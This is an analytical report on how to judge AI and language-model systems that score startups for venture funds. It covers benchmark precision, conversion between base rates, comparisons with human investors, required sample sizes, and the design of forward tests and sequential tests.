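Most evidence on language models' calibration comes from questions whose answer is often yes. In Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved to yes. The base-rate score of 0.216 on the Polymarket questions implies that the less common answer occurred about 32% of the time. Startups in a realistic applicant pool succeed less often than that.

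Tests on common events can't show whether a model distinguishes 1% from 3%. Forecasting 3% for events with a true chance of 1% raises the Brier score by 0.0004, one sixtieth of the smallest advantage that the Claude models had over the base rate. A model could make this mistake on every rare event and still match superforecasters on ForecastBench. For an investor, a threefold error could reverse the decision. Even overestimating by a factor of about 1.7, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, would turn a true chance of 3.1% into 5.1%. In the earlier example, where a success returns 20 times the investment, a 5.1% chance is just above break-even, but at the true 3.1% the fund should expect to get back only 62% of its money.

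Startups also take years to succeed or fail, and public information about them is scarce. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to find out how far this extends to other kinds of question. Alexander adds that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, which matters to a fund whose applicants build AI products.

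Good calibration on average can hide errors in a single field. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched the observed rates, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. If crowd forecasts can be biased in this way, a model's record on elections and interest rates is weak evidence that its scores for seed-stage companies are calibrated.

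PHBench provides the most direct evidence for rates near 1%. Its models' average forecasts were too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6, even though the prompt included the base rate. PHBench tested only three models, with one prompt and 11 rounded numbers per launch, so newer models with fuller information may do better. Until someone shows that they do, a fund should treat a language model's stated probability like DIALECTIC's decision score, using it to rank companies and converting it with real outcomes before reading it as a probability.

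## Comparing the system with human investors

A fund that already has analysts and partners needs to know whether a system would choose investments better than they do. Chen and colleagues built VCBench partly to compare language models with investors, and report that most of the models did better than the investors. That result depends on how many founders each model picked and on a conversion between two base rates.

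### Nine models and their picks

VCBench contains 9,000 founders, most of whom started US companies between 2010 and 2018. In total, 810 founders succeeded under the $500 million definition. Chen and colleagues had nine language models predict each founder's success or failure from anonymised details of their education, jobs, industry and earlier exits. They split the founders into six groups of 1,500, each with 135 successes, and averaged the results.

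The published results are percentages, but the counts can be calculated from them. In the first group, DeepSeek-V3 had a recall of 5.2%, or 7 of the 135 successes. Its precision was 77.8%, so it must have made 9 picks. The table adds up the counts from the six groups and gives a Wilson interval for each total.

| Model | Successes / picks | Published precision | 95% interval | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
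| GPT-4o | 131 / 449 | 29.1% | 25% to 34% | 16.2% | 0.251 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 / 182 | 37.6% | 31% to 45% | 8.4% | 0.221 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82 / 275 | 29.5% | 25% to 35% | 10.1% | 0.212 |
| o3 | 57 / 134 | 42.4% | 34% to 51% | 7.0% | 0.209 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 478 / about 2,770 | 17.2% | 16% to 19% | 59.0% | 0.201 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 394 / about 2,330 | 16.9% | 15% to 18% | 48.6% | 0.194 |
| GPT-5 | 35 / 64 | 53.7% | 43% to 66% | 4.3% | 0.162 |
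| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 560 / about 4,440 | 12.6% | 12% to 14% | 69.1% | 0.151 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 / 42 | 59.1% | 42% to 71% | 3.0% | 0.118 |

DeepSeek-V3 has the highest precision, but it picked only 42 founders out of 9,000. In the first group 7 of its 9 picks were correct, followed by 4 of 8 in the second, 3 of 7 in the fourth, 5 of 6 in the fifth and 5 of 12 in the sixth. It made no picks in the third. The published 59.1% is the average of the five groups with picks, so the group with 6 picks counts as much as the group with 12. Pooling the picks gives 57%, and the interval around that figure overlaps heavily with those of GPT-5 and o3.

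Mahesh and colleagues list GPT-5's precision as 59%, compared with 54% in the VCBench paper. They don't explain the difference, but three more correct picks out of 64 would produce it.

DeepSeek-V3 also missed 786 of the 810 successes. At the real-world base rate of 1.9%, an average firm that screens 200 companies a year would see about four successes each year. With a recall of 3%, the model would find one success roughly every nine years.

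### The leaderboard since 2025

Newer models have replaced all nine of these, and specialised systems now lead the public leaderboard. Ihlamur lists the top three as of April 2026. Verifiable-RL (F0.5 of 0.366) trains a language model by rewarding predictions that match outcomes. Policy Induction (0.340) has a model write an investment policy from labelled examples and revise it after mistakes. Random Rule Forest (0.281) has a model write more than 100 yes-or-no questions about founders, keeps the most precise ones and combines their answers by vote. All three come from Vela Research or from co-authors of VCBench, so results from outside groups would be useful.

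In September 2026, Qu found Verifiable-RL still in first place. GPT-4o was still the best general-purpose model, scoring 0.257, probably because few people have entered newer models rather than because those models are worse.

A language model may not be necessary for this task. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) reports that a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, achieved an F0.5 of 0.246 on the public half of the data.

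Ihlamur's own model, also mostly decision trees, picked 224 founders in the private half, 73 of whom succeeded. Ihlamur argues that founder data can't support much better results, because 84% of successful founders had no earlier exit and looked almost the same as the failures on every feature tested. Verifiable-RL and Policy Induction both score higher than Ihlamur's model, which suggests some room for improvement, though perhaps not much.

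### Converting precision between base rates

Chen and colleagues compare the models with three human baselines. The market index has a precision of 1.9%, which is the share of all startups that succeed. Y Combinator, a programme that gives very young companies money and training, has 3.2%, and top-tier venture firms have 5.6%. These figures come from the real market, while the models chose from a dataset in which 9% of startups succeeded.

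To compare them, we need to know what a system's precision would be at a different base rate. Suppose a system picks a share s of all successes and a share f of all failures. Among N companies with base rate b, its picks include N × b × s successes and N × (1 − b) × f failures. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds of success among the picks:

odds among picks = b / (1 − b) × s / f

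The first part is the odds of success before picking. The second part, s / f, is the *likelihood ratio*, or how much more likely the system is to pick a given success than a given failure. If successes look the same in both populations, and failures do too, this ratio doesn't change with the base rate.

GPT-4o's precision of 29.1% is equivalent to odds of 0.291 / 0.709, or 0.410. The 9% base rate gives prior odds of 0.09 / 0.91, or 0.099, so the likelihood ratio is 4.15. At a base rate of 1.9%, the prior odds are 0.0194. Multiplying them by the same likelihood ratio gives odds of 0.080, or a precision of about 7.4%.

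| | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 1.9% | Precision at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 1.0 | 1.9% | 9% |
| Y Combinator | 1.7 | 3.2% | 14% |
| Top-tier firms | 3.1 | 5.6% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 7.4% | 29% |
| o3 | 7.4 | 12.6% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (pooled) | 13.5 | 21% | 57% |

Chen and colleagues instead multiplied the human figures by the ratio of the base rates, though they acknowledge that precision doesn't scale linearly. Their method puts top-tier firms at about 26%, three points too high. It can't be right in general, because it would turn a precision of 25% at the lower base rate into 118% at the higher one. Mahesh and colleagues later listed Y Combinator at 14.0% and top-tier firms at 23.0%, which match the odds calculation.

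The error is much larger when precision is not converted to a common base rate at all. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* describes its model as roughly 13 times better than the average venture fund. This figure seems to come from comparing the model's 25.1% precision at a 9% base rate with the market's 1.9%. Converted to the market's base rate, the model's precision is about 6.2%, which is 3.2 times the average and only slightly above that of the top-tier firms.

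GPT-4o's lead over top-tier firms is also modest, at 7.4% against 5.6%. After conversion, the interval for GPT-4o's figure is 6.2% to 9.0%. Chen and colleagues don't say how many investments the human figures are based on. If the 5.6% came from 28 successes in 500 investments, its interval would be 3.9% to 8.0%, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

### When the conversion fails

The conversion assumes that successes are similar in both populations, and that failures are too. This may be nearly true for successes. Chen and colleagues estimate that about 45,000 US startups fit their criteria. A success rate of 1.9% would give 855 successes, close to the 810 in VCBench. If both estimates are right, the dataset contains most of the real successes and about a fifth of the failures.

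The failures are more of a problem because VCBench leaves out companies with middling outcomes. These companies count as failures in the real market under the same definition, and they probably resemble successes more than the clear failures do. GPT-4o picked 3.9% of the failures in VCBench. If a tenth of real-world failures were middling companies, and GPT-4o picked 10% of those and 3.9% of the rest, its real-world precision would be 6.5% rather than 7.4%.

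The conversion can also fail when a change in the market shifts the base rate. In a funding boom, weaker companies may raise enough money to count as successes, which makes successes harder to tell from failures and lowers the likelihood ratio.

The calculation for investors assumes that they choose from all startups. Strong founders tend to approach well-known firms first, so a top-tier firm probably sees a better pool than the whole market. If 4% of the companies in that pool were future successes, a precision of 5.6% would mean a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. Much of the firm's advantage would then come from its reputation rather than its choices.

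### Differences that no conversion can fix

A model can pick any founder in a dataset, but a fund has to persuade the founder to take its money. In Ihlamur's training data, founders with one earlier exit succeeded 22.8% of the time and founders with two succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 8.5% for those with none. Investors know such founders are promising and compete for them. If one of these founders turns down a fund's offer and later succeeds, the comparison credits a model that picked the founder but not the fund.

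The models also have the benefit of hindsight. Even if a model can't identify a founder, its training data may show which industries did well after 2012, which an investor in 2012 could only guess. VCBench states each founder's industry, so a model could use this information when scoring founders.

Investors see the product and the market and meet the founders, which gives them information that VCBench leaves out. Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who are introducing AI tools in venture capital and concluded that AI systems struggle to replicate gut feeling and the conviction that investors form through personal contact. The interviews show what practitioners believe, but not whether gut feeling and conviction make investors more accurate.

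Investors also consider the return they expect, which depends on price. If two companies would be worth the same after succeeding, one with a 6% chance of success at a $40 million valuation is a worse investment than one with a 4% chance at $10 million, but a benchmark based only on whether companies succeed would reward picking the first.

A label that defines success by large funding rounds can count an excellent investment as a failure. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) examines a Chicago seed fund, which had invested in one company that raised less than $1 million and then sold for almost 70 times the investment. Still, funding was a reasonable guide to returns for most of the portfolio. Half of the 26 investments that had raised at least $10 million were worth more than three times their cost, compared with 10% of the 63 that had raised less.

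### One fund's choices from start to finish

Jang and Kaplan's data are especially useful because they include the companies that the fund rejected. The fund considered 8,815 deals between 2015 and 2021, studied and scored 366, and invested in 114. Jang and Kaplan looked up how much venture capital each company had raised by March 2024. The table covers companies in the Midwest, the fund's target region, and excludes later-stage deals.

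| Fund's decision | Raised $1m or more | $10m or more | $25m or more | $50m or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected without scoring | 24% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Scored, then rejected | 61% | 15% | 5% | 2% |
| Funded | 88% | 32% | 13% | 4% |

If success means raising at least $10 million, the fund's precision was 32%, with a Wilson interval of about 24% to 41%. The base rate across all three groups was about 8%, so the lift was about 4. The fund's record is a much more reliable human baseline than the six investments in DIALECTIC's data, though it covers only one fund.

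The fund's recall was low. Its portfolio contained about 36 of the roughly 430 companies that raised $10 million, and it had rejected about 350 of the others without scoring them. A small fund couldn't have invested in most of those, but a better first ranking could help most by picking out more of them for scoring.

### Choosing winners or helping them win

In a comparison, investors may appear to judge companies well partly because they help those companies succeed. They advise companies, recruit staff and introduce other investors, and a famous firm's name can attract customers and money. Qu cites evidence that closer monitoring by venture firms affects how companies perform.

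A top-tier firm's support for its companies could account for much of its record. If that support doubles a company's chance of success, the companies picked by a firm with 5.6% precision would have succeeded 2.8% of the time without it. The likelihood ratio for the firm's choices alone would then be about 1.5 instead of 3.1. The support would also add to a model's measured precision when the model picks companies that top-tier firms supported, although the model did not contribute to their success.

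Jang and Kaplan's middle group, the companies that the fund scored and rejected, helps to separate the effect of the fund's selection from the effect of its help. The fund put no money into these companies, yet they were about twice as likely to raise $10 million as those it hadn't scored. Selection probably explains most of that gap, although Jang and Kaplan cite a British study in which close examination by a fund was associated with better results even for rejected companies.

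The gap between funded and rejected companies is harder to interpret. Jang and Kaplan think selection explains most of it, because the fund gave little operational advice and many of the rejected companies found other investors. The fund's first cheques averaged only $110,000, so its money can't explain rounds of $10 million. But the fund did try to help its successful companies raise more venture capital, which is what the label measures.

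### What investors' scores and confidence predict

Kerr and colleagues found less skill at the successful firm whose partners' scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with returns. The scores did not differ significantly between investments that returned more than three times their cost and those that did worse. Kerr and colleagues also cite a study of angel investors (individuals who invest their own money), in which interest in the funded deals had a correlation of less than 0.1 with success.

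These results are compatible with Jang and Kaplan's, because Kerr and his co-authors looked only at companies that had already passed selection, while Jang and Kaplan compared funded companies with rejected ones.

Investors may also give too much weight to founders. At the Chicago fund, the team score differed more between funded and rejected companies than any other score. The team score predicted whether a company would raise $1 million, but not whether it would raise $10 million. The product score predicted the larger rounds. Companies with high scores for both product and market were more likely to raise $10 million than the companies the fund chose. Jang and Kaplan tried several combinations of scores on the same companies, so this last result may be partly luck.

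In *Venture Capital (Mis)Allocation in the Age of AI*, Lyonnet and Stern (2022) reach a similar conclusion from French administrative data. Using an algorithm, they found that venture capitalists funded some companies that did predictably badly and passed over others that did predictably well. They think investors favour founders who fit a stereotype of success. Jang and Kaplan object that the French data don't show which companies the investors had considered, so some of the companies they apparently passed over may never have asked for money.

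There is better evidence that some individuals have lasting skill. In *Is the VC Partnership More than the Sum of its Partners?*, Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf followed venture capitalists as they moved between firms and estimated that the individual partner matters two to five times as much as the firm in explaining performance. A system that beats the average investor may therefore still do worse than a fund's best partner.

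Zacharakis and Shepherd (2001), in *The nature of information and overconfidence on venture capitalists' decision making*, tested 51 venture capitalists and found significant overconfidence in 96% of them. More information raised their confidence but lowered their accuracy, so the extra material that investors see may not always be an advantage.

Zacharakis and Shepherd also report a strong link between overconfidence and poor accuracy, with a correlation of magnitude 0.70. If they measured overconfidence in the usual way, as confidence minus accuracy, part of that link is automatic, because lower accuracy increases the difference. Overconfident investors may also still rank ventures well, because overconfidence is a failure of calibration.

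### Investors and algorithms with the same information

A comparison is fairer when both sides have the same facts about the same companies. In *Human Versus Computer*, Retterath (2020) trained a decision-tree-based algorithm on 77,279 European early-stage companies, using outcomes over three to five years. Retterath then gave 111 venture professionals one-page summaries of ten companies and asked them to choose the best five. The algorithm beat the median investor by 25% and the average investor by 29%.

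The test involved many investors but only ten companies. The algorithm would have a 25% lead if, for example, it made five correct choices and the median investor made four. With another ten companies, the median investor could easily come out ahead, and adding more investors wouldn't change that. Choosing half of a short list is also much easier than finding one company in a hundred.

In *It's a Peoples Game, Isn't It?!*, Blohm, Antretter and colleagues compared an algorithm's investment returns with those of 255 business angels on an investment platform. The angels did better than the algorithm only if they had extensive experience. This suggests that a fund should compare a system with its own experienced partners rather than with a general average. Using returns also avoids having to choose a label.

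### Agreement with investors isn't accuracy

Some studies compare a model's output with an analyst's work rather than with what happened to the companies, which is quicker because nobody has to wait for outcomes. Vismara, Latifi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI powered venture screening*, ran a language model agent on 61,814 early-stage ventures. The agent worked 537 times faster than a human analyst and sorted companies into groups about as distinct as the analyst's. This is useful for organising a database, but distinct groups don't show which companies will succeed.

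Even close agreement with investors' scores would say little about accuracy. Suppose a model's scores correlated at 0.9 with those of the partners in Kerr and colleagues' study, whose own scores correlated at 0.1 with returns. If r and s are these two correlations, the model's correlation with returns must lie in this range:

r × s ± √((1 − r²) × (1 − s²))

That is anywhere from −0.34 to 0.52. If the model only imitated the partners with some random error, its correlation would be 0.09, slightly worse than theirs.

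The share of identical decisions can be even more misleading. If a fund and a model each pick one company in a hundred at random, they will agree about 98% of the time, because both reject nearly everything. *Cohen's kappa*, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance. The model in this example would score zero. But even a kappa of 1 would only show that a model makes the same decisions as the fund, including its mistakes.

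Those mistakes can be built into a system's design. DealsFlow, for example, gives founders the largest weight, as agreed with the fund's investment committee. If that committee overrates founders, as the Chicago fund may have done, the system's scores will have the same bias, and their high agreement with the committee's judgements will make it look like a strength.

Matching the investors' decisions is a sensible goal for the model if a fund only wants faster initial screening. If the fund wants better choices, it needs to compare outcomes for the companies on which the model and the investors disagree. When they make the same decision, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases can't show which of them chooses better.

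## Planning a test that could establish reliability

The number of companies a test needs depends on the claim it has to support. A few dozen picks can be enough to show that a very good system beats chance, but it can take thousands to show that a system is about as good as professional investors. A fund that works out the number before starting may find that it can't test the claim it had in mind, at least not alone.

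### How many picks each claim needs

To estimate precision p to within a given margin at 95% confidence, a fund needs about this many picks:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

Estimating a precision of 5% with a margin of 2 percentage points requires about 456 picks (3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004), roughly 23 of which would succeed.

A comparison of two systems also requires a choice of *power*, the chance that the test will detect a real difference of a given size. With 80% power and the usual 5% limit on false positives, each system needs this many picks:

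n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the false-positive limit and 0.84 sets the power. Telling a precision of 10% from one of 5% takes about 430 picks per system, and smaller differences take many more. Chen and colleagues put the precision of top-tier venture firms at 5.6% and that of Y Combinator at 3.2%. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 1,140 investments from each.

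The last column of the table assumes the survey average of four investments a year.

| Claim | Example | Data needed | Years for one fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than chance, by a lot | 10% precision, 2% base rate | 55 picks | 14 |
| Better than chance, by a little | 4% precision, 2% base rate | About 500 picks | 125 |
| Precision known to within 2 points | 5% precision | 456 picks | 114 |
| Better than a simple baseline | 10% against 5% | 430 picks each | 108 |
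| At most 2 points worse than investors | Both really 5.6% | 1,630 picks each | About 410 |
| Right overall level of probability, to within about 20% | 2% base rate | 100 successes among 5,000 companies | 25, if the fund scores all 200 companies it screens each year |

In the first row, the system passes if at least four of its 55 picks succeed. Random picks would pass about 2.4% of the time, and a system with a true precision of 10% would pass 81% of the time.

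Even a busy fund invests too rarely for most of these tests. Fortune (2024) reported that QuantumLight, a venture firm that finds companies with an algorithm, expected to make about one investment a month. At that rate, it would need 38 years to make 456 investments.

If success means raising a Series A, which is usually public, a fund can follow every company the system ranked highly and count it as a pick, whether or not the fund invested. The five funds in DIALECTIC's data added 3,441 companies to their watchlists in 2021. At that rate, picking the top tenth would give them 344 picks a year between them, enough for the 430-pick comparison after 15 months of scoring. Precision would probably be lower in the top tenth than among the few companies ranked highest, so the fund should plan for the lower figure.

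All these numbers assume that picks succeed or fail independently, so the test should cover several years even if one year supplies enough picks.

### Comparing systems on the same companies

When two systems score the same applicants, only successes that one system picked and the other missed can separate them. If a is the share of the first system's picks that are successes the second missed, and b is the reverse, each system needs about this many picks:

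n = 7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

Suppose the first system has a precision of 10%, the second has 5%, and the first picks four out of every five successful companies that the second picks. Then a, the share of successes picked only by the first system, is 6% of each system's number of picks, and b, the share picked only by the second, is 1%. Each system needs about 220 picks, instead of the 430 it would need without pairing. If the two systems never picked the same successful company, pairing would not reduce the number of picks needed.

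The reduction in sample size can be much larger when the two systems are nearly identical. Tang, Carson and colleagues calculate that, with 142 investments, a 95% interval for DealsFlow's AUC on write-offs extends about 0.10 either side of the estimate. The interval for the difference in AUC between the full system and the version without guardrails was 0.006 to 0.050, or about 0.022 either side. Narrowing the first interval to that width would take about 20 times as many investments. Two unrelated systems would make less similar mistakes, so a fund comparing them should expect a smaller reduction.

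### A forward test, step by step

Tang and colleagues call a forward test, which scores live applications before their outcomes are known, the cleanest way to avoid hindsight bias. It also avoids most of the missing records that shrank DIALECTIC's dataset, because the fund saves the evidence when it makes each decision.

1. Freeze the model, prompts, search settings and threshold. Bae and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-5 mini, which is better than a name that the provider can point to a new model. Providers also withdraw old versions, so a model with downloadable weights is safer for a test lasting several years.
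2. Write down the label, the horizon, the main measure, the number of picks and any margin for "as good as", and deposit the document in a public archive.
3. Score every application when it arrives, including those that an analyst would reject at a glance. Score a simple baseline beside it. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* describes one that runs on a laptop in under two minutes, so cost is no reason to leave it out.
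4. Run the system several times on each company and rank companies by their average score.
5. Save the full text of everything the model read, then timestamp the scores. DealsFlow's first-stage records keep the titles and addresses of web pages but not their text, which isn't enough to repeat a run.
6. Hide the scores from the people who decide. Otherwise the fund can't compare their judgement with the system's, and its money and advice may go to the companies that the system liked.
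7. When each company reaches the horizon, have someone who hasn't seen the scores look up the outcome in public records.

For the timestamp, the fund can publish a *cryptographic hash* of each month's scores. This is a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if any score does. Outsiders can later confirm that the fund didn't alter the file, and they learn nothing about the applicants in the meantime.

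A fund that bought the system to save time may find step 6 hard to accept. As a compromise, it could hide the scores for a randomly chosen half of the applications and base the human comparison on that half. DealsFlow can automatically reject applications that score below a threshold, and Tang and colleagues recommend that people review a sample of those rejections. A forward test should track the outcomes of all the automatically rejected applications.

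If a fund scored applications throughout 2027, tracked each one for 36 months, and allowed three more months for late announcements, it would have its full results in March 2031.

### Forward tests so far

The most complete forward test of language models on new ventures used crowdfunding, where the outcome is known within weeks. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested 19 models on 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter. All the projects had launched after the models' training cutoffs. The models read anonymised summaries of about 500 words and judged which project in each pair would raise more. Each model compared all 435 pairs twice, once in each order, and its ranking ordered the projects by number of wins. The researchers deposited the forecasts in a public archive before the outcomes were known.

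The human forecasters read the same summaries. Some 346 managers made three comparisons each, which together produced one crowd ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on camera without any technology.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
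| Crowd of managers | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

The gap between Gemini and the crowd is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001), but the gap between Gemini and the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Gemini was also chosen as the best of 19 models after the results came in, so its 0.74 is probably too high. The average across all 19 was about 0.51. That figure doesn't depend on choosing the best model, and it is still above every human result, though only just above the best investor's.

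In a second sample of 26 projects, judged only by models, correlations were somewhat lower. GPT-5 variants and Gemini 2.5 Pro again did well.

Thirty projects were enough to show this because each raised a measurable amount, from $10 to $481,926. With a yes-or-no label and a 2% base rate, there would probably have been one success or none. The choice of measure also matters. The crowd's top five projects raised 85% as much as the true top five, while the best investor's five raised 50%, even though the crowd's overall ranking was much worse than the investor's.

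Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that crowdfunding is an incomplete proxy for how a venture performs. Backers are mostly ordering a product, so the amount they pledge is a poor guide to whether the company will be worth anything in seven years. The test is good evidence that language models can forecast how a new product will be received from a short description, but weaker evidence about seed investing.

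QuantumLight is the best-known trial with real investments. Its first fund had made 17 investments when it closed, all recommended by its model, according to the news site Sifted. Axios (2025) described a QuantumLight fund that would leave investment decisions entirely to AI, but Raison (2026), an investor in the fund, says the algorithm shortlists the top 4% of companies and a team of experts makes the final decision. If Raison is right, the fund's returns will measure the model and the experts together.

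Raison also says that QuantumLight's model consistently beats the top 10% of venture funds in backtests and live data. Seventeen young investments can't establish that. Even a model with a true precision of 10% would have a 17% chance of no successes in 17 picks. When QuantumLight closed a second fund of $500 million in August 2026, The Next Web's *Revolut’s Nik Storonsky closes a $500m fund for his algorithm-run venture firm* (2026) described the firm as still trying to prove that using data to choose investments works better than relying on people. QuantumLight could provide more evidence by publishing the outcomes of every company on its shortlist, including those its experts turned down.

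### When the model is obsolete before the results arrive

Outcomes take between 18 months (PHBench) and about eight years (VCBench) to arrive, and few systems stay unchanged that long. SignalRank, a company that selects venture investments with a model, announced its fourth version around its two-year mark and supported it with a backtest of returns over five years. Nobody could have completed a five-year forward test of any earlier version by then. A fund has four partial remedies, and each depends on an assumption that may be wrong.

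*An earlier outcome.* One option is to measure an outcome that comes sooner and tends to precede success, as medical trials sometimes measure a chemical in the blood instead of waiting for deaths. *YC Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) applies this idea to 196 startups from one Y Combinator batch. The task is to predict which 20 will lead the batch three months later, just before the startups present to investors. Each startup's result is the higher of two scores, one based on signs of demand such as revenue and the other on how often Google results mention its web address.

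Benhenda tested only a baseline that ranked startups by Google mentions from before the application deadline, not a language model. The baseline found 14 of the top 20, but only 11 startups had public demand figures. Google mentions largely determined the rest of the top 20, so the baseline was partly predicting later mentions from earlier ones. It found 6 of those 11 startups, when random picks would have found about one. This result is more impressive, although startups that publicise their revenue may be the ones that had already attracted publicity.

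A proxy can be closely linked to success and still mislead. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies reach an early milestone and 10 of those succeed, while 10 of the other 900 succeed. A system picks 50 companies, 25 of which reach the milestone. That is five times the overall rate, a lift of 5. If those 25 are typical of companies that reach the milestone, the system's lift on real success is 2.8. If they reached it through publicity and are no more likely to succeed than the other 900, the lift is about 0.6, which is worse than chance. The fund can check the link between milestone and success in older companies for which it knows both outcomes, but a new system may favour a different kind of company, for which the link may not hold.

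Funds could also pool their results. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* reports that the investors it classes as the best took part in 225 seed and early-stage deals in a single quarter, so a large group could collect 456 picks in about six months. Adding up the picks would assume that the system works equally well at every fund. A *hierarchical model* instead estimates a separate precision for each fund and pulls it towards the group's average, more strongly when the fund has little data or when the funds differ little.

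Suppose the group's precision is 5% and the model gives that figure the weight of 60 picks. A fund with 4 successes in 40 picks would then get an estimate of (3 + 4) / (60 + 40), or 7%, instead of its own 10%. This assumes that nothing known in advance, such as a focus on biotechnology, sets the fund apart. Estimating the average precision of funds in general also requires enough funds. If true precision varies between funds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, an estimate from five funds has a margin of error of at least about 1.8 points, however many picks they make.

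If the fund stored everything that the old model read, it can test a new model on the same material. This prevents live searches from revealing the outcomes, but the new model may have learned them in training. The fund can reduce that risk by dropping every company that had already succeeded or failed by the new model's knowledge cutoff and counting only later outcomes. It still has to assume that the model learned nothing else useful about the remaining companies, such as that one had won a large new customer. The test also can't measure how well the model scores the companies that succeeded fastest, because the fund will have dropped them.

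The last remedy is to test a fixed procedure instead of a fixed model. The fund might commit to always using one provider's newest model, with the same prompts, and picking the top-scoring 5% each month. The test would measure the procedure's average performance across several models. That average would help the fund judge the next model only if that model did at least as well as the others.

The Kickstarter results give some reason to doubt this. Claude models ranked near the bottom despite strong results on common benchmarks, and a small version of Google's Gemma did better than one nearly seven times its size. In PHBench, Ihlamur and colleagues likewise found that the most capable Gemini model didn't rank launches best.

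A fund can check part of this without waiting for outcomes by running the old and new models on the same applicants and comparing the rankings. When GPT-5 variants ranked Kickstarter projects, most pairs of rankings correlated at 0.80 to 0.97, but the smallest variant, which also forecast much worse, correlated with the others at only 0.44 to 0.65. If an upgrade changes the ranking that much, the fund should treat the new model as a separate system and start the count again.

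Saving the evidence and comparing versions take little effort, so a fund should probably do both regardless of its other choices. Pooling data across funds would help most with the shortage of successes, but only if the funds agree on a label before they start.

### Looking at results as they arrive

A fund will want to check results before 2031, but checking repeatedly and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produces too many false positives. A useless system would pass about 14% of the time with five evenly spaced checks and about 19% with ten. *Sequential analysis* keeps the overall false positive rate at 5% by setting stricter rules for stopping. With five planned checks, one simple rule is to use a threshold of 0.016 instead of 0.05 at every check.

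Updating the test after every pick is convenient when successes are rare. Suppose the base rate is 2% and the fund wants to know whether the system's precision is 10%. The fund starts with a running score of 1. Each success multiplies the score by 5 (10% / 2%), and each failure multiplies it by 0.918 (90% / 98%). The fund concludes that the system beats chance if the score ever reaches 20.

If the system picked at random, the average multiplier would be 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918, which equals 1. The score would therefore not tend to grow, and the chance of it ever reaching 20 would be at most one in 20, however often anyone checked it. Three successes in the first 24 picks would be enough to reach 20. After 36 failures in a row, the score would fall below 0.05, and the fund could reasonably stop.

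The test compares how well a precision of 10% and the base rate of 2% fit the results. The score of a system with a true precision of 4% would tend to fall, even though that is twice the base rate. The fund should therefore set the higher figure at the lowest precision that would make the system worth having.

A success may appear after eight months, while a company counts as a failure only when the 36-month horizon ends. If the fund updated the score as news arrived, it would count the successes first and the failures years later, and the score could reach 20 even if the picks were random. Each pick should therefore enter the calculation only when its 36 months are over. Sequential analysis can shorten the later part of the test, but it can't produce a result before the first pick reaches 36 months.

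### A checklist for published backtests

The right-hand column applies the checklist to a hypothetical report from a company that sells a scoring system. The company's headline claim is that its system is "four times as accurate as venture capitalists", with a precision of 40% against their 10%.

| Question | The hypothetical report |
|---|---|
| What counts as success, and did every company have the same time to achieve it? | A Series A by September 2026, for companies first funded between 2019 and 2022, so some had twice as long as others |
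| What is the base rate in the test, and among real applicants? | 15% (60 of 400 companies), against perhaps 2% |
| Could later information have reached the system? | Yes: it saw company names, searched the live web and used a model trained into 2026 |
| How many picks and successes produced the precision? | 20 picks and 8 successes, a 95% interval of 22% to 61% |
| Did the evaluators choose the settings on other companies? | No, they reported the best of 30 prompts on the same 400 |
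| Did a simple baseline score the same companies? | No |
| How many human decisions are in the comparison, and from which companies did people choose? | 10 investments with 1 success, an interval of 2% to 40%, from an unknown pool |
| If the scores are probabilities, did anyone check them against outcomes? | It calls a score of 70 "70% confidence" but gives no check |
| Do repeated runs give the same picks? | One run only |
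| Did anyone register the scores before the outcomes? | No |

The comparison with investors fails first, because a gap at least this large in the system's favour would appear about 10% of the time even if the system and the investors had the same precision.

The claim to beat chance is weaker than it first looks. Twenty random picks would include eight or more successes only 0.6% of the time, but if 30 prompts with no predictive value had made independent picks, the best would have had about a 16% chance of at least eight successes. Hindsight could account for more of the result, and the report doesn't show how much.

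Even if the 40% were genuine, it would fall to about 7% (interval 3% to 15%) among applicants with a base rate of 2%. A fund that is still interested in the system could ask the seller to score the fund's next 200 applicants now, and keep the file to compare the scores with later outcomes.
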